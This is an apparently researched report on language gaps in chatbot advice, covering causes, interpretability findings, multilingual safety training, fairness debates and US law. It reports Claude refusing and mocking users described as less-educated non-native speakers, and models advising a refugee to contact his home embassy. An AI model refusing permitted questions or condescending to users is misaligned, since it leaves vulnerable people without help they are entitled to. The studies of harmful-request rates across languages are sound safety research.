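Advice that suits most people can endanger refugees and undocumented migrants. One Farsi answer told a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. When someone asked how to enrol an undocumented child in school, a model suggested contacting the local authorities, which linguists feared could lead to deportation. A checklist for ordinary residents might count both suggestions as useful. A complete answer must also warn these users whom not to contact.

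The linguists could see which language they were judging, and Respond Crisis Translation, which provides human translators, has an interest in the result. The three models are no longer current. The examples are serious enough to justify repeating the evaluation with newer models, but they don't show how often a refugee would receive such advice today.

The evidence on tenancy and employment is even thinner. Wang and Suresh included labour protections among their subjects, but they recorded which country's rules an answer assumed, not whether the advice was right or complete. Georgia Appleseed, a legal charity, describes a pilot of only twelve answers in *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using*, and its Spanish scenarios are still being planned.

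### Government chatbots

Governments also run their own chatbots, which can answer from official documents. In *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey's Public Services* (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026), Singh and Rivera audited 56 US state and territory websites for SNAP, which helps people on low incomes buy food. Some of the chatbots were easy to reach but struggled with complicated eligibility questions and performed inconsistently in Spanish. The published summary gives no figures, so the size of the problem is unknown. New Jersey, which must by law translate vital documents, had no SNAP chatbot, and Singh and Rivera built a bilingual prototype that answers from official text.

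Official text helps only if the software finds the right page. *UAE GovTrust Scope Filtering Gains and Routing Failures in Bilingual Public Service* (2026) tested a search system for public services in the United Arab Emirates in Arabic and English. Limiting the search to the relevant service improved the results when the system identified that service correctly. But an irrelevant date or place in the question could cause the system to misidentify the service, and the filter might then exclude the page with the answer. People often mention such details, for example by giving an old address before asking about a new permit. The stress test covered only six services, and no independent experts had checked the material, so the test can't show whether Arabic and English speakers would get equally good service.

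A chatbot should tell users when it cannot find an answer, but many do not. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that models tested by the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tried to answer every question about UK public services and rarely indicated that they lacked an answer.

*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) proposes a test in which assistants for places such as government service halls receive equivalent requests in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. An assistant's style may vary by language, but not the services it promises or the risks it will take. By that standard, a friendlier greeting in Cantonese would pass, but a promise to waive a fee would fail if the assistant made it only in Cantonese.

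## Why language changes the answer, and attempts to correct it

Developers need to know what causes a gap between languages in order to close it. Researchers have proposed six causes, each of which leads to different predictions. The strongest evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change a suspected cause and see whether the answers change, while the rest of the evidence is correlational.

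| Proposed cause | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Less training text | Gaps follow the amount of text in each language | Mostly correlation |
| Text of a different kind | A new mix of text changes the answers, even if the amount stays the same | A related intervention on training labels |
| Preference tuning centred on English | Reward models favour different habits in different languages | Interventions, mainly on refusals |
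| Internal processing that leans on English | Answers in other languages resemble translated English | Interventions on output language and content, not on manner |
| Conversational norms in the text | Answers follow speakers' habits, even in high-resource languages | Correlation |
| Search results from different countries | The gap closes if the chatbot reads the same pages in both languages | Correlation |

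### The amount and kind of training text

Anthropic suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with plentiful data. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) sent harmful requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 in 12 European languages. The version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) gave harmful answers to 2.0% of requests in six languages with plentiful text and 18.5% in six with less, which fits Anthropic's suggestion. For the version with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 1.6% and 4.4%, so a larger model can apparently make up for some of the shortage.

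The amount of training text can't explain every difference. For example, several models gave fuller health answers in Chinese than in English. The effects of bad test questions can also be mistaken for effects of scarce training text. *HealMed* (2026) compares models' scores on machine-translated medical questions with their scores on expert-reviewed versions. The scores differed by an average of 4.9 percentage points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, more than in any higher-resource language.

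The kind of text a model learns from in each language may matter too. Anthropic suggests, for example, that professional writing might be overrepresented in some languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) quotes earlier work observing that health information also varies with national policy and practice. To test whether the kind of text affects answers, a developer could train two copies of a model on equal amounts of Hindi, one mainly from forums and the other from official documents, and compare their answers.

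A related experiment changed the labels in the training data instead. *HerHealthEval* (2026) tests how well models judge the urgency of messages about women's health. A model trained on risk labels that were uneven across languages almost always underestimated the urgency of French and Arabic messages. Using the same labels in every language removed the extra errors outside English. The faulty model scored well on consistency because it gave nearly everything the same low rating.

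### Whether reward models score equivalent answers alike

*M-RewardBench* (2024) found that the reward models used in post-training performed worse outside English. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) used the professional translations from *M-RewardBench* to test whether reward models give the same answer the same score across 23 languages.

Four reward models and four language models acting as judges all scored equivalent answers differently depending on the language. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic answers got some of the highest scores, while English, French and Italian answers got some of the lowest. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with a smaller share of web text (rank correlation −0.81).

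This matters most when a developer uses one pass mark for all languages. With the mark set at the median score, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. In one example, a user asked why free speech leads to hate speech. An answer that accepted this loaded premise scored −4.51 in English and failed, but its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed. A developer who used such a pass mark to select training examples would be stricter in English than in Ukrainian.

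But a higher score for a whole language would not by itself make a chatbot warmer or more cautious in that language. Preference training usually compares answers to the same prompt. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a reward model adds a bonus b to the score of every Hindi answer, the difference between the scores of two Hindi answers, A and B, is (r_A + b) − (r_B + b), which is still r_A − r_B. The bonus cancels out unless the chatbot can get it by switching languages. To make Hindi answers warmer than English ones, the reward model would have to score encouragement higher in Hindi than in English.

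Zhou and colleagues found that 18.8% of the variation in scores after centring depended on the combination of language and answer, so an effect like that could exist. But their test material is sorted into chat, safety and reasoning, so it doesn't show whether praise or warnings get higher scores in some languages than in others.

Other experiments also make it hard to blame English ratings in general. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), two reward models favoured English answers, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found. That test kept the prompt in one language and translated only the answer, so a reward model's preference may depend on whether the prompt and answer are in the same language. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) took a reward signal from a model tuned in English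 and applied it to other languages. That signal picked the better of two answers more often than a reward model trained on multilingual votes from Chatbot Arena.

### Reading a model's intermediate layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it represents each position in the text as a long list of numbers, h, which the next layer adjusts. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a matrix, U, which has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. This gives each token a score, which the model converts into the probability that the token comes next.

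Researchers use a method called the logit lens to apply this final step early. They take the list from, say, layer 15, calculate U × h, and convert the scores into probabilities. They then add up the probabilities of English words and, separately, those of words in the language of the answer. Repeating this at every layer shows which language has the higher total at each one.

Using the logit lens in 2024, Wendler and colleagues found that multilingual models lean towards English in their middle layers and move to the target language later. *OpenSeal* (2026) found the same pattern on a Chinese task throughout the training of two models. English probabilities were generally lower in the model trained on a more multilingual mix of text. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 moved towards English at an earlier layer than two other models, one of which reasons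 in Japanese. It also warns that the logit lens is suggestive and does not establish cause. The method applies a step designed for the last layer to a middle layer.

Activation patching is a stronger method, in which researchers change a layer and observe the effect. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, chose passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They ran the good translation and copied the list of numbers that one layer produced at the end of the prompt. They then ran the bad translation, pasted that list into the same layer, and let the model continue. As a control, they pasted in a list from an unrelated passage.

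In Gemma 3, a model with 34 layers, patches from runs that produced English had almost no effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, they began to switch the output into English. A patch at layer 15 raised the output's overlap with the correct English translation by 8.0 points on a 100-point scale, and a patch at layer 16 raised it by 28.5. Patches from unrelated passages worked equally well, so at this point the patch carried a general signal for English, not the meaning of the passage.

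The meaning appeared one layer later. On a four-option reading test, accuracy with patches from the matching question was 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while patches from unrelated questions left it near chance. The model settled on a specific language other than English only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models.

These patches changed the language and content of the output, but nobody measured whether they made it warmer or more cautious. An English-leaning middle stage would also explain answers that are too similar across languages better than answers that differ. It could produce the Romanian advice on mourning that read like a translated English template, but it doesn't explain why Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian. A model that leans towards English words also doesn't necessarily favour English sources. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025)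 found that Llama 3.1 selected which retrieved document to cite at around layers 18 to 20, and didn't favour the English ones at an earlier stage.

### How reading and writing in another language change advice

Experiments can also separate the effect of reading a question in another language from the effect of answering in it. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave eight models 600 questions, translated into 12 languages, about problems with friends, family, partners and colleagues. In one version, the model read the translated question but answered in English. In another, it read and answered in the other language, then translated its answer into English for scoring. As a control, the researchers translated the question back into English before the model saw it.

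The table uses their averages, measured in standard deviations from the answers to the original English questions. Subtracting one version's result from another's gives the effects of reading and writing.

| Quality | Translating the question there and back | Reading it in the other language | Writing the answer in that language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to feelings and relationships | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.26 | −0.38 |
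| Tentative words | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Practical guidance | −0.09 | −0.23 | −0.22 | −0.54 |

Attention to feelings fell mostly when the model wrote in the other language, but practical guidance fell both when it read the question in that language and when it wrote the answer. A chatbot that receives a question in Korean and answers in English may therefore sound much as it does when asked in English but give less usable advice. The effect of writing includes any damage done when the model translated its answer for scoring. GPT-4o scored the first and third qualities, and a word-counting program scored the second.

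These results only partly fit conversational norms. Attention to feelings fell in all four groups of languages, from −0.31 in the Romance languages to −0.46 in the East Asian ones, whereas it should have risen in some if the models were following each language's habits. The recommended actions varied more. When the models had to choose between confronting someone, withdrawing and finding another route, they chose confrontation 34% of the time in both English and the other Germanic languages, but 23% of the time in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. That resembles a preference for indirectness, but Won and Hu did not compare the advice with what speakers of those languages would give, and they warn against treating it as evidence about those speakers.

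Speakers' norms explain the evidence on certainty better, since the hedges and strengtheners that Rathi and colleagues counted broadly matched linguists' descriptions of those norms. Even there, no intervention has shown that the models learned the habit from speakers' text rather than from raters.

Search is easier to test, because a researcher can give a chatbot the same documents in both languages. The audit of US voting answers kept web search on, so it can't show whether the chatbots found worse pages in Spanish or made worse use of equally good ones. *Linguistic Nepotism* gives some reason to suspect the sources, since the models it tested were generally more likely to cite documents in the language of the question. So a Spanish speaker's answer may rely on a Spanish page even when the English one is more complete.

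### Training on several languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested whether safety training in one language carries over to others. They started with versions of the two Llama models whose safeguards other developers had removed, then trained them on pairs of answers to harmful requests. The preferred answer in each pair was a refusal. The table gives averages across the 12 languages.

| Languages in the training data | Harmful answers, 8B model | Harmful answers, 70B model | Replies in the user's language, 8B model |
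|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 59.4% | 67.9% | 91% |
| English only | 2.5% | 5.1% | 69% |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.2% | 2.9% | 82% |
| All 12 equally | 3.5% | 0.5% | 68% |
| All except English | 2.1% | 2.0% | 71% |

English-only training made the small model refuse requests in every language, but it often replied in a different language from the request. Only 23% of its replies to Slovak requests were in Slovak, down from 74% before the training. A Slovak speaker might be unable to read why the chatbot refused or where it suggested getting help.

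Balanced training didn't solve this problem. The small model replied in the right language about as often on average, but some of the errors moved to other languages. The share of French requests it answered in French fell from 98% to 22%, although the training data included as much French as English. The large model almost always replied in the right language after every kind of training.

For the large model, the main benefit of balanced training was safety. After English-only training, it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests, compared with 1.5% after balanced training. But the balanced set had 34,668 examples and the English set had 2,889, so some of the improvement may come from more data rather than more languages.

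Only caution improved, and only for requests that a chatbot should refuse. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, but the researchers' other tests measured fluency and correctness, not needless refusals. Leaving out English reduced the small model's fluency in the lower-resource languages from 2.0 to 1.1 on a five-point scale.

Developers can also correct the reward model. Zhou and colleagues adjusted the pass mark for each language, which reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. The correction requires software to identify the language, and that software can mislabel mixed text. When the researchers put Hindi content inside an English frame, the software labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Applying the English pass mark to this text raised acceptance from 50% to 75%.

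Training a model to answer consistently across languages requires choosing which answer the languages should agree on. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* tries two targets, the model's English answers and the pooled answers of all languages. Either can work for a mathematics problem, but using English as the target for advice on a family dispute could make the answers agree by removing what was local in them.

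### Translating into English and back

A chatbot could give every user the fuller English advice by translating the question into English, answering it in English and translating the answer into the user's language. In Won and Hu's experiment, translating the question back into English reduced the loss of practical guidance from 0.54 to 0.09 standard deviations. They did not test translating the English answers into the user's language, which could undo the benefit for a real user.

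Krasnodębska and colleagues did test the full round trip, on a small set of everyday requests. Translation made the small Llama more fluent and correct in lower-resource languages but helped the large one little. It therefore helps most when a model writes the user's language badly, and may do little for a leading chatbot.

Translation often makes differences in politeness smaller. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) trained scoring models on native speakers' ratings and used them to compare translations with text written by native speakers. Translations from English clustered around neutral politeness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation in Japanese was 0.20 for native text and 0.09 for translations. A very warm answer and a rather cold one would both come out closer to neutral.

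Ordinary measures of translation quality did not detect this, so a developer's translations could score well and still flatten every answer. The systems tested, which included GPT-4 and Google Translate, are now old, so current ones may do better.

Translation can also lose facts that an answer depends on. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes a model that, reasoning in English, read "two letters to each of them" as two letters in total and answered incorrectly. The same mistake with "two tablets for each child" would be more serious. Translation may also drop the word that identifies a local benefit or custom in a question.

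### Instructions about tone and completeness

The easiest remedy is an instruction, because a developer can add it without retraining the model. Havaldar and colleagues told a model to preserve the style of a text when translating it. The correlation between the politeness of the original and that of the translation rose from 0.53 to 0.60 on average, and from 0.39 to 0.55 in Japanese. Adding five examples by native speakers, chosen to match the intended style, raised the average to 0.70 with almost no loss of measured translation quality, but this method requires rated examples in every language.

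Won and Hu also tried giving models a cultural identity by telling them to answer the English questions as native speakers of each language, but this was less successful. These answers used more positive words than those written in the language itself, so a developer who judged them by friendliness would think they had improved. But their practical guidance was 0.98 standard deviations below the English baseline, compared with 0.54 for answers in the language itself.

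Models also follow instructions better in some languages than in others. *Imperative Interference* (2026) measures how closely four models followed the same hidden system instructions in English, Mandarin, French and Spanish. On a scale from 0 to 1, Anthropic's Haiku averaged 0.85 in English and 0.74 in Spanish, while Mistral averaged 0.73 in English and 0.79 in Spanish. Haiku followed one instruction perfectly in English and not at all in Mandarin. A rule such as "always list the danger signs" could therefore widen the gap between languages that it was meant to close, so developers would have to test it in each language.

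Anthropic proposes adjusting Claude's values through its system instructions or character training, then checking the result with Anthropic's four axes. The axes would show a change in warmth or caution, but a checklist would be needed to catch an answer that leaves out a deadline or crisis line number.

### Retrieving local official sources

Retrieval gives a chatbot approved documents to work from, so it relies less on what it learned in training. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India that works in English, Hindi and Assamese. It searches vetted guidelines for India and answers from the passages it finds. For dangerous symptoms, it sends advice that experts wrote in advance.

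The researchers tested the system with questions based on 150 invented patients, in all three languages. Of 270 questions that called for medical care, it recognised 239, or 88.5%. It missed no immediate emergencies in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese, and treated a further five, six and three respectively as problems that could wait until later in the day. In total, it failed to give the most urgent advice in five, seven and six cases, out of about 45 per language. Those totals are too close to show a difference between the languages, though missing an emergency is worse than delaying care for one.

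The system became more cautious partly by checking each answer after writing it, which produced 160 of the 263 warnings to seek care. The added caution also led to 24 false alarms among 180 harmless questions. Extending the system to new countries would be expensive, since each one needs its own guidelines and experts to write the emergency advice.

Finding the right document doesn't guarantee a complete answer. On a separate set of 100 questions, the search method that Jha and colleagues chose placed only 43% of the relevant passages among its first ten results. Another method found 48%, but the chosen one ranked clinically important passages higher and led to more correct and complete answers.

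Translation can also interfere with retrieval. Jha and colleagues search with the user's original words to avoid losing relevant passages, and use an English version only for later steps that require it. *TSWAP* (2026), a health assistant for Thailand, translates questions from seven other languages into Thai, the language of its documents, and then answers in the user's language. Everyone gets information from the same local source, but the wording still depends on how well the underlying model writes each language. TSWAP's developers have not yet evaluated Malay, Russian and Korean separately.

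## Whether fairness requires the same answer in every language

The consistency view favours training a chatbot to give the same answer in every language, while the adaptation view favours having it draw on local documents so that its answers differ. Researchers on the two sides seldom answer each other's arguments, according to *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, a September 2026 paper that reviews the medical literature and surveys professionals. Many researchers assume consistency when they build a test. For example, the makers of two sets of medical questions translated a Spanish licensing exam and kept the Spanish doctors' answers as the correct ones, without consulting doctors elsewhere.

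### The case for giving the same answer

The language of a question doesn't change the safe dose of paracetamol for a child of a given weight, how a drug works, or when voter registration closes. If a chatbot states one of these facts in French but omits it in Turkish, no difference between the two cultures can justify the omission.

Developers can't rely on users to report such omissions, because few people notice what an answer leaves out. A rule that the facts must match across languages gives auditors something to check. Without that rule, developers could excuse almost any omission by saying afterward that they had adapted the answer to the culture. The survey's researchers warn that people could misuse their findings to justify harmful answers as cultural adaptation.

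The harm also falls on people with fewer other sources of help. KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) estimates that about 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English in 2024. They are more likely to have gaps in health insurance and poor health, partly because of language barriers. An English speaker can check an incomplete answer against a government website or a doctor's advice, but a Pashto speaker may find neither in a language she understands, so the same omission can harm her more.

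But answers can match and still be bad. For example, every answer checked in the six-language health study left out the urgency of stroke treatment. The consistency view therefore needs a standard for what the shared answer should contain, and in practice that standard is often the English answer.

### The case for local answers

Good medical advice can differ between countries. US guidelines for osteoporosis combine bone density with a risk calculator with about ten variables. Guidelines in German-speaking countries use a calculator with bone density, sex, age and about 50 other variables. If a patient in Vienna asks how her doctor will assess her, she needs to hear about the Austrian method. Prices, services and polite forms of address differ too.

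*Beyond the Rubric* (Dey et al., 2025) describes what can happen when a test ignores such differences. The researchers tested Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that an Indian charity built for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. They used questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, which lists criteria for a good answer to each question. Myna Bolo answered 244 of 330 questions on sexual and reproductive health, and an automatic grader gave its answers consistently low scores. Two of the researchers, both native Hindi speakers, then read the answers and found many of them accurate and suitable for India.

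| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What the criteria required |
|---|---|---|
| Is it legal to breastfeed in public? | Yes, and people generally accept it; a shawl gives privacy | US legal protections and how laws vary between countries |
| What does it cost to have an IUD (contraceptive coil) fitted? | Nothing in government hospitals; private fees vary | US insurance coverage and a price in dollars |
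| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Low-mercury fish common in India, such as rohu and katla | A list based on the US market |

None of these questions named a country, so a woman in Mumbai or a woman in Chicago could have typed them. The criteria were unfair to the woman in Mumbai, but Myna Bolo's answers would have been little use to the one in Chicago.

The examples are convincing, but Dey and colleagues don't report how many of the low scores were unfair, and they worked with the charity that built the chatbot. Some low scores also had nothing to do with culture. When a user wrote "heavy bleed 48", Myna Bolo answered as if 48 were a number of hours, but the criteria were based on it being her age. Most importantly, the study covers only English answers, so it shows that a good answer depends on where the user lives but doesn't show whether it also depends on her language.

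Language is a poor guide to where someone lives, as the Spanish questions about voting in Arizona showed, and this is a problem for the adaptation view. Chatbots may rely on language too much even when they have better information. *Multilingualism is a blind spot in AI systems*, from CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, describes research at the institute in which the language of a prompt affected models' political answers more than an assigned nationality did. If the same is true of health questions, a Dutch speaker in Canada might get advice meant for the Netherlands even after saying where she lives.

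Sometimes a phrase and its translation differ in meaning. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a survey about someone who has never skied but has studied books and videos about it. Only 19% of English speakers said that this person knows how to ski, compared with 68% of Japanese speakers. In another case, someone had gained the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training, and 79% of English speakers but only 17% of Japanese speakers said that this person knows how to sing. One linguistic analysis suggests that the Japanese phrase concerns how one ought to do something, rather than what a person can do.

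Most Japanese speakers and most English speakers give opposite answers to the questions about skiing and singing, so a chatbot that answers a question the same way in both languages must contradict most speakers of one of them. In 2024, ChatGPT answered no to both questions in both languages, so it disagreed with most Japanese speakers about skiing and with most English speakers about singing. Microsoft's Copilot agreed with the majority in each language on both questions. The two chatbots used the same underlying model, so the difference probably came from later choices by the two companies, though neither may have intended it.

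Practical advice can usually convey the same facts in every language if the wording is allowed to differ. For example, a nurse who wants to find out whether a man can inject his own insulin can ask if he has done it before, instead of asking if he knows how.

### What 348 professionals preferred

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* surveyed 348 medical professionals, anthropologists and specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software, in Germany, Spain and the United States. Each chose between two statements. The first was that the language of a medical question should not influence the answer, which should rest only on current scientific knowledge. The second was that language is part of cultural identity, which brings its own ideas of illness and healing, so the answer should follow the medical practices of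 the language's culture.

| Group | People | Chose consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical professionals, Germany | 60 | 65% |
| Medical professionals, Spain | 57 | 53% |
| Medical professionals, United States | 53 | 43% |
| NLP specialists, average of the three countries | 121 | 61% |
| Anthropologists, average of the three countries | 57 | 19% |

At least 75% of the anthropologists in every country chose adaptation. Among the medical and NLP groups, only the German medical professionals had a statistically significant preference. Even that result is fairly weak, because six such tests at the usual 5% level have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive.

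The gap between German and US medical professionals was also statistically significant. The researchers suggest that Americans are more aware of cultural differences in medicine. As evidence, they found that the United States had the highest share of medical papers about culture, followed by Spain and then Germany, the same order as support for adaptation. But with only three countries, two rankings will match by chance one time in six.

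The choice between two statements limits what the survey can show because it doesn't separate an answer's content from how it is communicated. Neither statement fit a doctor who wanted the same dose in every language but a gentler tone in some. Respondents could write their own answers, but the researchers assigned these to one of the two views where they could and left out the rest. The most common theme in the 44 relevant comments at the end of the survey, raised in 13 of them, was that the content should stay the same while the communication adapts.

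The statements also contrasted science with culture. A US doctor who wants screening advice to follow US guidelines, which are both scientific and local, could reasonably have chosen either. The second statement also ties medical practice to the language of the question, not to the patient's country. In eight of the comments, people objected that language and culture are different.

The researchers did not survey patients, and they found no study that tested whether consistent or adapted answers lead to better outcomes for users. They also asked 11 language models to answer the survey in the role of each kind of professional. In the role of medical professionals, the models favored consistent answers across languages 84% of the time when asked in English, but 69% of the time when asked in German.

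### Keeping the facts and varying the manner

The comments suggest a middle position, in which a chatbot would keep the facts, the urgency and the next steps the same in every language, and vary the form of address and the examples. Local facts such as an emergency number would depend on where the user is. Although other cases are harder, this works well for a child's fever, where parents need the same danger signs everywhere but may expect a different greeting.

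In one HealthBench question, a user whose period is almost two weeks late asks if this is normal. Myna Bolo reassured her, listed common causes and suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance". The grader gave this no credit, because the criteria required a clear recommendation to take a test if she was sexually active. Dey and colleagues defend the softer phrase as equivalent in practice and more respectful, given the taboo on premarital sex in India.

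The hedged phrase may not be equivalent for every reader. A woman who trusts her contraception may decide there is no chance she is pregnant and skip the test, while a condition that mentioned sex directly would have included her. Dey and colleagues didn't ask women how they understood the phrase. The effect of a hedge can also depend on the language, since Japanese–English bilinguals relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. The chatbot could avoid the difficulty by saying that a test is the usual first step when a period is this late, which keeps the next step clear without asking about her private life.

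The question is more serious when a patient has a poor prognosis. A patient might write that her cancer has spread to her liver and ask what will happen now. If the facts must be the same in every language, it seems that every answer should give the typical survival time. But some patients don't want that figure straight away, and others want a relative with them when they hear it. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* cites a project in Latin America whose researchers recommend designing health chatbots to account for the family's role in decisions.

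If a chatbot gave cancer patients survival figures in English but only comfort in Spanish, it would be guessing from their language what they want to know. It could instead ask patients in every language whether they want the figures, give them to those who do, and avoid giving false hope to those who don't. All patients would then have the same access to the facts, even if they heard them at different times. If a patient is deciding whether to have more chemotherapy, the chatbot should also tell her that the prognosis matters to that decision.

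Adapting an answer can also mean leaving out information the user needs. One HealthBench user had given birth two weeks earlier, was crying every day and couldn't sleep. She asked for medicines, perhaps herbal ones, or home remedies. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and a visit to a doctor, while the criteria included giving examples of antidepressants. Dey and colleagues reply that such drugs require a prescription in India and that the chatbot's makers designed it not to suggest medication. That is a good reason not to recommend a particular drug, but a poor one for failing to mention that doctors can prescribe treatment, because a woman who doesn't know this may rely on the tea instead of seeing a doctor.

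In Dey and colleagues' summary, Myna Bolo answered the fish question by naming fish to eat but none to avoid. The American list of high-mercury fish may not suit Mumbai, but a pregnant woman there still needs to know which fish in her own market are risky. Neither the chatbot nor the criteria provided a local list.

### Equal wording, equal quality and equal outcomes

People who want chatbots to treat languages fairly may mean different things by fairness. One standard is equal wording, which requires each answer to be a faithful translation of the others. Another is equal quality, which requires each answer to be as accurate, complete and clear for its readers as the others are for theirs. A third is equal outcomes, which requires readers of each language to end up equally well off.

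The question about the cost of an IUD shows a problem with requiring the same wording in every language. A perfect Hindi translation of an American answer would give a woman in Mumbai a price in dollars and describe insurance she can't get. An answer about prices and coverage in India would help her more, even if almost every sentence differed from the English version.

Equal quality is a better test of fairness. The chatbots in the US voting audit failed it because their Spanish answers were incomplete or wrong more often than their English ones. English and Spanish speakers had to follow the same state voting laws, so local adaptation can't explain the gap. A Spanish answer could still meet this standard with different wording, for instance by adding a sentence on what a provisional ballot is.

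Even equal quality may not lead to equal outcomes. In an invented example, a chatbot lists the danger signs of a fever in 90% of its answers in both English and Hindi. Among parents who see the list, 80% of English speakers get help in time when a sign appears, but only 60% of Hindi speakers do. The list helps 72% of English-speaking parents (0.9 × 0.8) and 54% of Hindi-speaking parents (0.9 × 0.6). Even if every Hindi answer included the list, it would help only 60% of Hindi-speaking parents.

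Closing the rest of the gap would require finding out why Hindi readers don't act. If the list is too long, the developer can shorten it. In earlier work with users, Dey and colleagues found that people with limited literacy prefer brief next steps and warning signs to detailed guidelines. But if the nearest clinic is three hours away, rewording the answer won't help. So it is reasonable to hold developers responsible for equal quality but not for every difference in outcomes. They still need to study outcomes, because an answer that looks complete to an expert may not work for its readers.

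### Whether users can simply ask in English

Asking in English to get the best answer is at best a partial solution. Users would first have to know that their own language gets worse answers, and this option most helps people with good English, who need help least.

Chatbots may also give worse answers to people who appear to have weak English. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions in English. They put a short description of the user before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the user was described as a non-native speaker than when there was no description. On school science questions, the drop was smaller, and GPT-4's was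 not statistically reliable.

Claude refused to answer nearly 11% of the time when the user was described as a non-native speaker with little education, compared with 3.6% when no description was given. The other two models refused such users no more often than usual. About 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking. In one case it declined to answer a technical question, calling it "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude could answer the same questions correctly for other users.

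These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. A language model wrote many of the descriptions, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some were caricatures. The questions were in ordinary English, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone writes with mistakes but says nothing about herself. It also didn't test other languages, so it doesn't show whether these users would be better off asking in their own language.

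### What US law requires

US law treats language mainly as a matter of discrimination by national origin. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) explain the two main statutes in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits such discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 covers health programmes that the federal government funds or runs, as well as the insurance marketplaces.

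*Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a government rule for health care published in the eCFR, requires providers to take "reasonable steps to provide meaningful access". Language help must be free, accurate and timely, and must protect patients' ability to make their own decisions. A qualified human translator must review any machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, when accuracy is essential or when the language is complex. Youdelman and de Kervor explain that the rule also requires interpreters to preserve the speaker's tone and emotional level and leave nothing out.

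The Trump administration has narrowed language rights since 2025 but has not removed them. An executive order of March 2025 made English the official language. According to Youdelman and de Kervor, the order applies only to federal agencies, doesn't require them to stop offering other languages and leaves hospitals' duties unchanged. AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security cited the order in July 2026 when it withdrew its 2011 guidance on language access for organisations it funds.

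A more important change concerns disparate impact, which occurs when a practice harms one group more than others, intentionally or not. The Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did the same on 23 July 2026. HHS will now enforce Title VI only against intentional discrimination, though it may use statistical disparities as part of the evidence of intent.

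Whether the law covers unintended discrimination matters for chatbots because companies rarely intend a gap between languages. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, individuals have had to prove intent to sue under Title VI. The main way to challenge unintended discrimination had been a complaint to a federal agency, but that option is no longer available under Title VI at HHS.

The health-care rule under Section 1557 is separate, and providers must follow it whatever their intentions. A court voided some parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but the rest remains in force, according to the Federal Register (2026). The language provisions appear to be still in force in late 2026, since they were in the published regulations on 20 July 2026 and the HHS announcement three days later concerned Title VI.

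Whether the rule covers a chatbot depends on who provides it. HHS's *Section 1557* explains that the rule applies to health programmes that receive HHS funding, so it should cover a chatbot that a funded hospital uses to advise its patients. Youdelman and de Kervor also list organisations under contract to funded ones, which might include the chatbot's supplier. A general service such as ChatGPT probably falls outside the rule, because answering health questions does not make it a federally funded health programme.

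The rule is hard to apply to chatbots, even in a hospital. If software translates an English leaflet into Spanish, a human translator can review the result before patients see it. A chatbot that writes directly in Spanish has no English original, and nobody can review each answer before it appears. The general duty to give accurate help would still apply, but the rule includes no method for checking thousands of new answers a day.

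### What European law requires

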